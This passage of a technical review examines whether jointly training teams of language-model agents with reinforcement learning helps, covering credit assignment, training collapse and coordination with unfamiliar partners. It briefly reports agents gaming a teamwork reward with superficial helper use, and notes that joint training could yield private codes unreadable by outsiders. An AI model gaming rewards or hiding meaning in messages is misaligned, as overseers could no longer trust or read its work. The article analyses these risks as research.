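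Hong and colleagues also report that a single agent trained with GRPO did worse than both teams, even though it had the sub-agent's search tools. Their evidence for ranking all three this way is the reward during training. The single agent also trained on half as many processors.

The comparison with the frozen sub-agent has a different weakness. The sub-agent that keeps learning gets more practice at searching, and up to half its reward is for searching well. It might have improved just as much if it had trained alone on the ratings of its searches. The published examples don't show whether it would have, because they mostly show improvements in the main agent. In one, the question is about a fish that became invasive after pet owners released it. The main agent left this condition out of its instructions to the sub-agent before training and included it afterwards. A main agent could learn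 to do that with a frozen sub-agent.

### Two coders who can't see each other's work

The coding experiments of Liu and colleagues, unlike their writing experiments, include a single model that has also trained on the task. Two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B work on a Python program at the same time. One writes a helper function and the other writes the main function, which should call the helper. Neither sees what the other is writing, so the main agent has to guess what the helper function will do. This makes the task a little like the climbing game, since a good choice for one agent depends on an unseen choice by the other.

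The method, MAGRPO (multi-agent GRPO), gives both agents the same reward for including both functions, writing valid Python, passing tests and using the helper properly. The agents earn the reward for each of these requirements only after they meet the ones before it. The single model is Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which has slightly more parameters than the two agents combined. HumanEval is a standard set of 164 programming problems, and CoopHumanEval contains problems chosen or written because they divide well into parts.

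| System | Tests passed, HumanEval (per cent) | Tests passed, CoopHumanEval (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained pair, writing at the same time | 42.5 | 40.1 |
| Untrained pair, writing in sequence | 56.4 | 55.2 |
| Single 7B model, trained | 65.6 | 66.7 |
| Pair trained together, one turn | 61.6 | 71.2 |
| Pair trained together, several turns | 68.4 | 75.0 |

Joint training raised the scores of the pair that writes at the same time by 19 and 31 points. The one-turn pair scored 4 points below the trained single model on HumanEval and 4.5 points above it on CoopHumanEval. This fits the theory, because the pair did better where the work could be divided. With several turns, the pair beat the single model on both sets, but it also received error reports between turns, which the single model apparently didn't.

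The reward for using the helper may encourage the appearance of teamwork. In some solutions, the helper did the main work, and the main function only added a backup or decoration. Communication can also replace much of the training. In a second writing task, where two agents expanded an abstract into an introduction, an untrained pair earned 87.7 per cent of the maximum reward when the second agent could read the first one's text, compared with 93.1 per cent for the jointly trained pair, which wrote without seeing each other's text.

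### Fine-tuning each role separately

*ProST* (Bijoy, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) is the best example of training the models separately. It builds teams for AppWorld, a test environment that simulates nine everyday apps, such as email, shopping and payments. An orchestrator sets subtasks, an executor writes code to carry them out, and a critic advises the executor when it gets stuck.

This experiment trains the models to imitate examples, unlike the reinforcement learning experiments. Llama-3.3-70B, a larger model, first solved the training tasks as a single agent, with hints where necessary. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then rewrote its solutions as exchanges among the three roles, which gave the researchers 2,708 examples. Each role trained on its own part of each example. No agent trained with a live partner, but the examples included the other roles' messages.

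| Base model | Single agent, untrained | Single agent, fine-tuned | Team, untrained | Team, fine-tuned by role | Team, fine-tuned by role with ProST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 3.6 | 24.4 | 5.9 | 25.6 | 30.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 14.9 | 34.5 | 20.2 | 35.7 | 42.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.6 | 26.2 | 5.9 | 25.0 | 32.7 |
| Phi-4-14B | 15.5 | 32.1 | 30.9 | 34.5 | 46.4 |

The numbers are percentages of tasks completed. With ordinary fine-tuning, the teams did about as well as the single agents. The two Qwen teams' 1.2-point advantage is no more than about two tasks. Separate training can clearly produce a working team, but most of the improvement seems to come from the same skills that help a single agent.

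ProST (progressive sub-task training) starts with a few subtasks from each example and adds more on later passes through the data. It raised the teams' scores by 5 to 12 points without any joint training. So a team trained role by role can look weak just because its training was poor. But the single agents didn't get progressive training, so the gain isn't evidence that teams are better than them.

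The advantage was also less consistent on harder tasks involving apps that did not appear in training. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen completed 16.8 per cent of these tasks as a fine-tuned single agent, 13.7 per cent as an ordinary fine-tuned team and 14.1 per cent as a ProST team. Phi-4 did better as a ProST team, completing 17.8 per cent, compared with 14.1 per cent as a single agent.

Separately trained agents reached 16 per cent on Plan-Path, but these results suggest that they might do considerably better if their training included realistic messages from a partner. The agents of Bijoy and colleagues also trained apart, but they had seen other roles' messages, and the 7-billion-parameter team improved from 5.9 to 25.6 per cent. The tasks and training methods differ too much for a direct comparison.

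### Comparisons from 2026

*Joint Optimization of Multi-agent Memory System* (2026) comes close to providing the missing control. It compares training the agents in a pipeline one at a time, while the others stay fixed, with training them all at once. Training them all at once worked better, both when the agents shared one set of weights and when each had its own. An unfamiliar prompt format is unlikely to explain the difference, because each agent trained inside the pipeline in both versions. The result suggests that agents benefit from adapting to each other as they learn, at least when one agent's output is the next one's input.

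Plain joint training did less well in *JoMoHa* (2026), in which an "Engineer" model writes the software environment where a "Solver" model works. Training both models on their joint results gave a success rate of 88.5 per cent, while a version that sampled new environments from the Engineer without training it reached 90.5 per cent. Joint training beat that version only with changes to how the models coordinated their learning, such as giving the part of the system that estimates future rewards information about the conditions of the collaboration. Each of four such changes raised the result to between 91.5 and 92.5 per cent, and all four together raised it to 97.0 per cent.

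*When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?* (2026) also found that training a single agent matched or beat joint training in most of the workflows it tested.

In *TeamGym* (2026), a coordinator has to question participants who hold different pieces of information. Two separate copies of Qwen2.5-7B trained on the same team payoff, and their score on questions derived from a set of legal contracts rose from 11.97 to 22.38 per cent. By update 20 of 80, the coordinator was questioning every participant in every problem. But this result comes from one training run, and a prompt could have told the coordinator to question everyone.

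There is less evidence from larger models. PettingLLMs reports a preliminary success rate of 97.5 per cent on Plan-Path for a jointly trained team of 32-billion-parameter models. It gives no result for a separately trained team of that size, so this doesn't show that joint training was necessary.

### Which results isolate joint training

| Study | Design | Gain | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|
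| Zhao and colleagues | Specialists trained together or apart, Qwen3-1.7B | 80 points on route planning | Separately trained agents had no practice with a partner's messages |
| *Joint Optimization of Multi-agent Memory System* | Pipeline agents trained all at once or one at a time | Training at once did better with shared and separate weights | Each agent may have received a different amount of training |
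| Hong and colleagues | Sub-agent kept learning or stayed frozen, Qwen3-30B-A3B | Ahead on three research benchmarks | Learning sub-agent got extra search practice |
| Liu and colleagues | One-turn pair of 3B models compared with a trained 7B model | −4.0 and +4.5 points in coding | No separately trained pair |
| Bijoy and colleagues | Team fine-tuned by role compared with a fine-tuned single agent | −1.2 to +2.4 points on AppWorld | No jointly trained team |
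| *JoMoHa* | Engineer and Solver trained, or Solver alone | −2.0 points, or +6.5 with four added mechanisms | Added mechanisms may account for the gain |
| *TeamGym* | Two 7B models before and after joint training | 10.4 points on contract questions | One training run and no separately trained pair |

The Plan-Path experiment and the memory pipeline come closest to isolating the effect of joint training. Both compare specialists trained together with specialists trained apart, so role specialisation alone can't explain their results. Extra compute is unlikely to explain an 80-point gap on Plan-Path, but it is harder to rule out for the memory pipeline. Neither experiment separates the effect of the team reward from the effect of learning alongside a partner that is also changing. The local-reward result in the software documentation is relevant to that question, but it needs independent replication.

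## When joint training makes agents worse

A team reward shows whether the team succeeded, but not which agents helped. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that most researchers trained only one model, usually the planner, and connected it directly to search and coding tools. Training the whole hierarchy wasn't yet practical, and a single model gave cleaner training signals. Researchers have since trained whole teams, and in several experiments some of the agents got worse.

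### How a team reward can reinforce a bad report

Suppose an orchestrator asks a sub-agent when a company was founded. The sub-agent confuses it with an older company of the same name and confidently reports 1962. The orchestrator checks the company's website, finds 1987 and answers correctly. Under a shared team reward, both agents get the same positive advantage, so training reinforces the mistake as strongly as the check that caught it.

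The reverse can happen too, as in the third of these four attempts at the same question:

| Attempt | Sub-agent's report | What the orchestrator does | Final answer | Advantage for both agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Misleading | Checks and corrects it | Right | +1 |
| 2 | Useful | Uses it | Right | +1 |
| 3 | Useful | Overlooks it | Wrong | −1 |
| 4 | Misleading | Believes it | Wrong | −1 |

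The misleading reports earn +1 and −1, the same rewards as the useful ones, so the sub-agent can't learn from these attempts which kind of report is better.

With enough attempts, the errors in the sub-agent's reward should average out, because the team succeeds more often after useful reports. But this takes longer when the orchestrator is better at catching mistakes. Suppose useful and misleading reports are equally common, and the team succeeds after 90 per cent of useful reports and 20 per cent of misleading ones. The average success rate is 55 per cent, and each kind of report is 35 points from it. If the orchestrator learns to rescue misleading reports, so that the team succeeds after 80 per cent of them, the average rises to 85 per cent and each kind is only 5 points from it. The standard deviation of a single right-or-wrong result is then about 36 points, so the sub-agent needs far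 more attempts to learn the difference.

Workers are often rewarded for wrong answers. In one experiment in *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*, three workers each attempted a mathematics problem and a synthesiser wrote the final answer. At the best checkpoint of the 4-billion-parameter team, 32 per cent of the workers' wrong answers came from runs in which the team's final answer was right.

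### Crediting sub-agents for their own reports

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Coordination*, address this with a method called LEAD-RL. The orchestrator and its sub-agents share one set of weights but get different instructions. The team makes four attempts at each question, and the only reward is for a correct final answer. The orchestrator gets the usual team advantage $A$. A separate model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, labels each sub-agent's report as helpful ($c=+1$), neutral ($c=0$) or harmful ($c=-1$), and the label determines how much of the team advantage the sub-agent gets:

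$$g(c,A)=\begin{cases}\max(A,0) & \text{if } c=+1\\ A & \text{if } c=0\\ \min(A,0) & \text{if } c=-1\end{cases}$$

The software sets a sub-agent's advantage to zero if it is negative after a helpful report or positive after a harmful one. In the example, the useful report in attempt 2 keeps its +1, the misleading report in attempt 4 keeps its −1, and the other two get zero. The software then divides each sub-agent's advantage by the number of sub-agents in that attempt whose advantage isn't zero, so that teams don't get larger updates just for starting more sub-agents. It multiplies the result by a weight that falls from 0.4 to 0.2 during training.

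This rule only filters the team's advantage. If all four attempts fail, $A$ is zero, so even an excellent report earns nothing. In Hong and colleagues' method, by contrast, a sub-agent can earn reward for a good search when the final answer is wrong.

The judge sees the question, the correct answer, the sub-agent's instructions, its report and the evidence its tools returned, but not the orchestrator's final answer. A report that uses good evidence to rule out a plausible wrong answer can count as helpful. An unsupported guess is neutral even if it is right, and a report is harmful only if it makes a confident, seriously misleading claim. The software treats any helpful or harmful label with a stated confidence below 0.8 as neutral.

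A report can be labeled helpful without having changed the result. Counterfactual methods such as COMA try to measure an agent's effect by comparing the team's result with an estimate of what would have happened if that agent had acted differently. In attempt 1, if the orchestrator would have checked the website whatever the report said, the sub-agent would get about zero counterfactual credit. LEAD-RL doesn't require this estimate, but it needs a judge with access to the correct answer.

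Wu and colleagues compared four versions of the 124-billion-parameter model Ling-3-Flash on BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. All three reinforcement learning runs started from the same supervised checkpoint and used the same data.

| Training | Accuracy (per cent) | Helpful reports (per cent) | Harmful reports (per cent) | Critical-path steps per question |
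|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised starting point | 72.50 | 27.11 | 12.89 | 403.37 |
| Orchestrator only | 70.39 | 27.42 | 11.21 | 421.76 |
| All agents, shared credit | 71.00 | 21.15 | 13.84 | 323.30 |
| All agents, LEAD-RL | 73.49 | 31.52 | 9.87 | 244.22 |

Critical-path steps measure how long the work takes when sub-agents run in parallel. They are the orchestrator's tool calls plus, each time it delegates, the calls made by the busiest sub-agent. If an orchestrator makes 10 calls and starts three sub-agents together that make 5, 8 and 20 calls, the critical path is 30 steps, although the team makes 43 calls.

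LEAD-RL scored 2.49 points higher than shared credit, and its critical path was 24.5 per cent shorter. The accuracy result is fairly weak evidence. BrowseComp has 1,266 questions, so the difference between two scores near 72 per cent has a standard error of about 1.8 points if the runs are independent. The drops below the starting point are also small enough to be chance. Longer training may explain some of the accuracy gain, because the LEAD-RL run has 60 recorded updates and the shared-credit run has 34. But it doesn't explain why LEAD-RL needed fewer steps. At update 30, both runs answered about 55 per cent of their training questions correctly, but LEAD-RL's average critical path was 132 steps and shared credit's was 226.

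The judge's labels give more direct evidence of a credit problem. Under shared credit, the share of reports labeled helpful fell by about 6 points. That run didn't use the labels in training, so its agents couldn't have learned or unlearned how to please the judge. LEAD-RL's increase in helpful reports is less convincing because the same labels guided its training. Wu and colleagues suggest that more reliable reports reduced the need for further searches, but they didn't measure this directly.

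Joint training can't explain why the team in which only the orchestrator learned scored lower. That team did slightly worse than the jointly trained team with shared credit. Most of the system's improvement came before reinforcement learning. The original model scored 58.0 per cent with sub-agents, and the supervised checkpoint scored 72.5 per cent.

### Parallel agents that get worse after a peak

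Better credit would not have prevented the declines in *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*. The researchers trained three kinds of team on mathematics and coding, using Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters:

- In Eval-Opt, a generator writes an answer and an evaluator accepts it or sends it back.
- In Voting, three generators answer independently and an aggregator chooses or combines their answers.
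- In Orch-Workers, an orchestrator makes a plan, three workers write solutions and a synthesiser gives the final answer.

Every agent received the team's reward. The researchers froze the base model and trained adapters, which are small sets of extra weights. In one arrangement all the roles shared an adapter, and in the other each role had its own. The three voters always shared an adapter, as did the three workers.

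All 36 combinations beat their untrained teams at their best checkpoints, but several with separate adapters later got worse. The table shows some of the mathematics scores, in per cent. "Last" means the last checkpoint tested within 300 training steps, and the final column gives scores for a model trained alone and then used in every role.

| Team and model size | Untrained | Separate adapters, best | Separate adapters, last | Shared adapter, best | Shared adapter, last | Model trained alone |
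|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting, 1.7B | 31.2 | 50.9 | 40.7 | 46.5 | 46.5 | 50.2 |
| Voting, 4B | 53.0 | 68.1 | 54.9 | 59.4 | 59.4 | 71.0 |
| Orch-Workers, 4B | 54.8 | 67.9 | 60.0 | 69.6 | 67.0 | 76.1 |
| Eval-Opt, 4B | 48.2 | 75.2 | 75.2 | 65.8 | 65.8 | 71.9 |

The larger Voting team lost nearly all its gains. In Orch-Workers, the 4-billion-parameter workers ended up worse than before training. Their own answers were right 45 per cent of the time at the start, 56 per cent at the team's peak and 34 per cent at the end. Much of this decline did not show in the team's score, because the team still solved about 60 per cent of the problems.

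The first version of *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*, from May 2026, attributed the decline to what it called gradient amplification, in which three voters see the same problem and receive the same reward, so they push their shared adapter in similar directions and it changes too quickly. The current version gives a more specific cause, which is that the voters' adapter gets three updates per training step while the aggregator's gets one. The training software updates an adapter once for every 512 outputs. Each step uses 64 problems with eight runs each, so the aggregator writes 512 outputs and the three voters together write 1,536. As training continued after performance peaked, the voters' word choices became more random and more of their answers reached the length limit.

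The researchers tested this explanation by changing the 1.7-billion-parameter Voting team. Accuracy still declined when they rewarded each voter for its own answer. It also declined when they removed the aggregator and trained only a generator, on its own answers, with the same number of samples and updates. But when they combined the three updates into one, the team learned just as quickly and showed no decline, even over a longer run, and its final accuracy was higher than that of the model trained alone. The researchers describe this as delaying the decline, since it might still appear later.

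These controls make the team reward and the interaction between agents unlikely causes of the decline in Voting. The team reward may still have done some harm, because late in training the gap between the voters and a model trained alone was larger with it. Each result comes from a single run, and the researchers didn't repeat the controls for Orch-Workers.

### Roles that compete for shared weights

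Sharing one adapter caused a different problem, and the explanation for it has also changed. The first version argued that a dominant role, for instance one that wrote more text or had more agents, could take over the shared weights. In the 0.6-billion-parameter Eval-Opt team for coding, the evaluator began writing Python solutions instead of verdicts. In the 4-billion-parameter Voting team, the aggregator began writing long justifications, more like the voters' answers, instead of the short choice it was supposed to give.

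The current version measures each role's share of the gradient and finds almost the opposite in mathematics, where the role with the shortest outputs often has too much influence. The software averages the training loss over the tokens in each output, so a 40-token verdict counts as much as a 4,000-token solution, and each verdict token has 100 times the weight of a solution token. As a result, the adapter learns much more about choosing answers than about solving problems. In coding, where the roles' outputs were closer in length, their shares were nearly even.

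To test this, the researchers gave longer outputs more weight in the 1.7-billion-parameter Voting team with a shared adapter. The team then reached 90 per cent of its comparison gain at step 136 instead of step 281, close to the separate-adapter team's step 109. But it also declined after its peak, as the separate-adapter team had, and the share of voters' answers that reached the length limit rose from 24.9 to 55.7 per cent. The old weighting had slowed the voters' learning, which may be why the shared-adapter team had seemed more stable. It is hard to tell how stable shared adapters are, because most runs ended at or soon after their peak.

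### An agent that looks worse alone

Joint training can succeed even when an agent scores lower individually. When the 4-billion-parameter Eval-Opt team with separate adapters was near its peak, its generator solved only 40 per cent of mathematics problems on the first attempt, compared with 64 per cent for a model trained alone, but the team solved about 75 per cent. The generator had learned to finish an answer mainly when it was likely to be correct, and 60 per cent of its first attempts ran into the length limit. The evaluator sent most of these back, and the generator completed many of them on a later turn.

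A rule that penalised every failed first attempt would discourage this strategy, since an unfinished attempt can be useful to the next turn. Credit for individual work therefore has to reflect how that work helps the team, as the labels in LEAD-RL are meant to do.

The joint strategy has a limited advantage, though. The model trained alone scored 76.3 per cent when the researchers let it use up to 15,360 tokens for one answer, the same limit as three of the team's turns combined. The joint strategy also didn't help the 4-billion-parameter team with coding. That team scored 30.3 per cent, while a model trained alone and used in both roles scored 39.3 per cent.

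### Partners that stop fitting each other

*JoMoHa* gives the clearest example of a failure that can occur only when two models are learning. One model, the Engineer, writes a program called a harness, which guides the other, the Solver, through tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. Before developing their own method, the researchers trained the two models in long alternating phases. The success rate rose from 83.0 to 90.5 per cent, then fell to 78.5, 48.5 and finally 31.5 per cent.

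To find the cause, they tested one saved harness with an earlier Solver and a later one. They also tested each Solver without a learned harness.

| Solver | Success without the harness (per cent) | Success with the harness (per cent) | Effect of the harness (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 82.5 | 78.5 | −4.0 |
| Later | 48.0 | 31.0 | −17.0 |
| Change | −34.5 | −47.5 | −13.0 |

The pair lost 47.5 points, 34.5 from the Solver's decline and 13 because the same harness was more harmful to the later Solver than to the earlier one. In one task, the later Solver cleaned a sponge and put it on a cart in 14 turns without the harness, but ran out of time after 50 turns with it. Because of a programming error, the harness didn't record that the sponge was clean and kept sending the Solver instructions to find and clean it. The earlier Solver completed the task despite the same error.

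The researchers suspect that bad guidance also damaged the Solver's training, because the Solver learned from attempts that the harness had misdirected. This is plausible, and a Solver trained without a learned harness reached 89.5 per cent. But that Solver didn't train in the same alternating phases, so the comparison can't show how much of the 34.5-point loss came from the harness.

*JoMoHa* repairs this by training both models on the same attempts and coordinating their updates in four ways:

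- The critics, the networks that estimate future reward, receive information about the task, the stage of training and the conditions of the collaboration.
- Each critic has its own reward scale, because the Engineer writes one program while the Solver acts over many turns.
- Each model gives less weight to attempts in which its partner behaved in a way that has since become less likely. If the Engineer is now half as likely to write the program it used, the Solver gives that attempt half the weight. The weights always stay between 0.5 and 2.
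- After every two rounds in which both models learn, the Solver gets one round of training while the Engineer stays fixed. This gives it extra time to adapt.

With all four changes in training, the final harness now helped the final Solver, raising its success rate from 91.5 to 96.5 per cent. The Solver's own ability also did not decline, as its success rate without the harness was 90.0 per cent partway through training and 91.5 per cent at the end.

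The 2-point gap between plain joint training and the version with a frozen Engineer is weak evidence of harm. ALFWorld scores come in half-point steps, which suggests about 200 test tasks, so the gap is only about four tasks. The much larger collapse under alternating training is stronger evidence. Still, an Engineer that writes a program is an unusual teammate. The harness could not correct its own error, whereas another language model might notice that the sponge was clean.

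### Separating the causes

The best evidence that a crude reward causes harm is that helpful reports became less common under shared credit. LEAD-RL kept the joint training and the team reward but changed how much credit each sub-agent received, and the reports improved. This problem should be worst when an orchestrator is good at hiding its sub-agents' mistakes.

The mismatch between the Engineer and the Solver comes from training them together, because each model learned to work with a partner that later changed. More accurate credit wouldn't be enough to prevent this, because a correctly credited attempt can still train the Solver to work with a harness that the Engineer no longer writes.

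Neither cause explains the decline in Voting, since a lone generator with the same update schedule also got worse. The imbalance in the shared adapter comes from how the software weights outputs of different lengths, and would remain even if every agent received perfect credit. Developers can correct both problems without giving up joint training. Experiments that leave such settings uncorrected may therefore underestimate what joint training can achieve.

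## Tests with partners an agent never trained with

In most experiments so far, researchers tested agents with the teammates they had trained with. Once deployed, an agent may also have to work with a person, another company's model or a new version of a teammate. Joint training should help less in these cases if, as theory suggests, the agents have learned arbitrary conventions.

### Self-play and cross-play

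In self-play, an agent trains with copies of itself, and its self-play score is the average reward it earns with them. In cross-play, researchers pair agents from separate training runs. Suppose one run of a two-player game produces the players $A_1$ and $A_2$, and another produces $B_1$ and $B_2$. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, define the cross-play score of the two runs as

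$$\text{XP}(A,B) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[J(A_1,B_2) + J(B_1,A_2)\right]$$

where $J$ is the expected reward of a pair. If the average self-play score is much higher than the average cross-play score, the agents depend on conventions from their own runs.

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game of ten levers. Two players each pull one lever without talking, and they score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents in self-play learn to pull one of the 1-point levers and get a perfect score. But agents from another run have probably chosen a different lever, so the expected cross-play score is only 1/9, or about 0.11. Pulling the 0.9 lever would score 0.9 with any partner who reasoned the same way, but an agent that maximises its self-play score never learns to do this because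 the other levers are worth more.

### Overcooked with human partners

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, tested this problem with people in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, and then plate and serve it for 20 points. The researchers trained separate agents for each of five kitchens, in three ways:

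- In self-play, the agent trained with itself.
- In population-based training, pairs of agents from a group trained together, and altered copies of the best agents regularly replaced the worst.
- In training with a human model, the agent started in self-play and gradually switched to a partner that imitated people.

To model human players, the researchers recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen and divided the games into two sets. They trained an imitation model on each set, then used one model as a training partner and the other as a test partner.

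The self-play and population agents did very well when paired with themselves but much worse with the test partner. The agent trained with the human model did much better with that partner than they did. The pattern was the same but weaker with 60 real people. The agent trained with the human model beat the other two in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of them in the remaining two. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the gap was smaller because people learned to work around the other agents' habits.

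In a kitchen with two pots, the self-play agent used only the top one, and waited there while its human partner filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, it moved as if everyone would walk in the same direction, and kept colliding with people until they gave way. These habits caused no problems in training because the agent's partner had them too.

Training with the human model is still explicit multi-agent training, because the agent earned a joint reward with a fixed partner. The experiment therefore shows that the choice of training partner matters, but it doesn't compare joint training with solo training.

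### Private codes in Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players build five stacks of cards, one for each colour, for up to 25 points. Players can see each other's cards but not their own, and they can give only a limited number of hints about colour or number, so agents have a reason to invent codes. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of an agent that hints "blue" to tell its partner to play the leftmost card. Agents from separate training runs can read the same hint differently. Hu and colleagues found one agent that used a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", while its partner took it to mean "play your second card".

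The researchers trained 12 agents with each of four methods, using four network designs and three runs of each. The base method was the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), then the leading reinforcement learning method for Hanabi. Some agents were also trained to predict whether each of their cards was playable, safe to discard or unknown.

| Method | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
|---|---|---|
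| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with the prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores are almost identical, so the collapse can't be predicted from them. Other-play, which Hu and colleagues introduced, recovered about 13 of the lost points. The prediction task recovered about 15 without other-play, probably because the task encouraged agents to act on facts about the cards instead of codes.

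### How other-play removes arbitrary conventions

Other-play uses a game's symmetries, which are ways of relabelling it that change nothing important. Swapping blue and green throughout Hanabi leaves the same game, and *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2022) counts 5! = 120 arrangements of the five colours. In each training game, the software gives each player its own random arrangement, so when one player hints "blue", its partner may see a hint about green. Each player still sees a consistent game, but the two can't rely on colour names to carry a secret meaning.

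Formally, if $\Phi$ is the set of relabellings and $\phi$ is one of them, chosen at random, the agents maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\left[J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2))\right]$$

where $\pi^1$ and $\pi^2$ are the two players' policies. Suppose the agents have a code in which each colour stands for a different card position. Under a random relabelling, a given colour keeps its name only one time in five, so the partner misreads four hints out of five. The code stops paying, and training favours hints that mean the same thing under any relabelling. In the lever game, relabelling mixes up the nine 1-point levers but can't turn any of them into the 0.9 lever. Choosing a 1-point lever then earns 0.11 on average, and the agents learn to choose the other one.

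Other-play works only if developers know the game's symmetries in advance, and it removes only the codes that depend on them. One of Hu and colleagues' other-play agents used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card", a code that works the same however the colours are rearranged. Their proof that other-play is the best rule for both sides to follow also assumes that the players share no meaningful labels.

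The method did help with human partners. Hu and colleagues asked 20 members of a board game club to each play one game with an other-play agent and one with a self-play agent. Pairs with the other-play agent scored 15.75 on average and lost all three lives in 45 per cent of games, compared with 9.15 and 85 per cent for pairs with the self-play agent. Pairs that lost all three lives kept their points, whereas *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* gives such games a score of zero. The other-play agent did better in 15 of 20 same-deck comparisons and tied in two.

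The self-play agent in this test had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random seed, the number that sets the random choices in a training run. Its low score with people shows that good cross-play between runs of the same program doesn't guarantee success with other partners. Wolski and colleagues ran a stricter test in Yokai, a cooperative game recently proposed as an alternative to Hanabi. They varied the network and details of the training code, then kept the 11 implementations whose agents played well enough with themselves. Other-play agents scored 4.89 on average with agents from the same implementation and 4.85 with agents from a different one. The similar scores are encouraging, although every partner had still trained with other-play.

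### Training with a varied population

A more general approach is to train an agent with many different partners. A large group isn't enough, because agents that learn together may all adopt the same convention. Carroll and colleagues found that population training didn't solve the problem, and Hu and colleagues didn't get high cross-play scores with it in Hanabi.

In fictitious co-play, developers first train a pool of partners in self-play, then train a new agent to work with all of them. If some partners walk clockwise around a kitchen and others anticlockwise, the new agent has to watch its partner before choosing a direction. But the agent learns only about the behaviour in its pool. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen with onions and tomatoes, where onion soup earns points faster. Every partner in the pool therefore makes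 onion soup, and the agent ruins the plan of a person who dislikes onions and wants to make tomato soup.

Developers can also look for conventions that work badly with the ones already in the pool. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested four agents with 25 people in Overcooked. Only the agent trained with the paper's full method, CoMeDi, did better than an expert human partner, and the evidence was fairly weak (p = 0.045). The agents that did not do better included one whose training conventions were chosen only for working badly together.

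Carroll and colleagues also suggested training one agent in many kitchens, so that it would have to learn habits that work in all of them. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) combines this with varied partners. In its human study, 73 people played in two kitchens with agents trained by six methods, and the combined method performed better than the alternatives.

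### Language models with unfamiliar partners

Language models should have less trouble with private codes than agents that learn a game from scratch. They have already learned the usual meanings of words like "blue", and models from different companies learn from much of the same text. But joint training could still produce a private code, because a reward for the team's result doesn't require messages to stay readable. A shared language also doesn't give models practice at teamwork. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models over Networks*, point out that models learn from text without real interaction between several parties.

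There is some evidence that general models can play together without their scores collapsing. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) had 17 language models play Hanabi. In one experiment, each player had to keep track of the game in its own notes. Teams of Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 points and teams of o4-mini averaged 11.3. When one Grok 3 Mini joined a team of o4-mini players, the score was between those two averages. In five-player games, the Grok 3 Mini player raised the team's score by about 1.7 points, though it took only a fifth of the turns.

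The players could communicate only through moves in the game, so their compatibility probably came from similar approaches to the game. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that the result is preliminary because it involves only one pair of models. The scores are also far below the 24 that specialised agents reach in self-play, and agents that play at this level may have few elaborate conventions that would fail with a new partner.

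The researchers had prompted these models to play, without training them together. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*, trained language models in self-play and tested them on new tasks. In training, a team had to choose the best of four options from a table of ratings. Each agent saw only part of the table and could share ratings or ask for them. The reward for sharing was based on the fall in team surprisal,

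$$\Phi = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 P(y^* \mid K_i)$$

where $P(y^* \mid K_i)$ is the probability that a calculator assigns to the correct option, given what agent $i$ knows. If a message raises this probability from 1/4 to 1/2 for two listeners, it is worth two bits. A true statement earns this reward only if the speaker had evidence for it.

This reward should discourage private codes. A set of rules and a frozen copy of Qwen3-8B extract the ratings from each message, so a statement that an outside reader can't understand gets no reward. Across seven unseen tasks, the three trained models improved by an average of 3.5 to 4.5 points per task. Versions trained only on the team's final result improved by 0.2 to 1.6 points. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the share of private facts that agents disclosed on one task rose from 68.5 to 74.3 per cent.

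All the agents in a team were copies of the same model, though, so these results show transfer to new tasks but don't test it with new partners. The role swap by Zhao and colleagues doesn't test new partners either, because the agents had trained together. To test for a private code, researchers could replace one trained agent with an untrained copy of the same model, or with a model from another company, and measure how far the team's score falls.

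### Sequential Agent Tuning

*SAT* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) claims that developers can replace an agent with a stronger one without retraining the rest of the team. The method, Sequential Agent Tuning, updates the agents one at a time, and each learns with the team as it is after the previous update. A limit $\delta_i$ on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, keeps each agent close to its previous behaviour.

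Leaving out sampling error, the method guarantees that one round of updates changes the team's expected reward by at least

$$\sum_i L_i \;-\; \frac{2\gamma A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sum_i\sqrt{\frac{\delta_i}{2}} \;-\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_i \zeta_i$$

Here $L_i$ is the estimated gain from agent $i$'s update and $A_{\max}$ is the largest possible advantage. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of later rewards, and $\zeta_i$ accounts for errors in the advantage estimates. The middle term is a deduction for how each update changes the situations the team meets.

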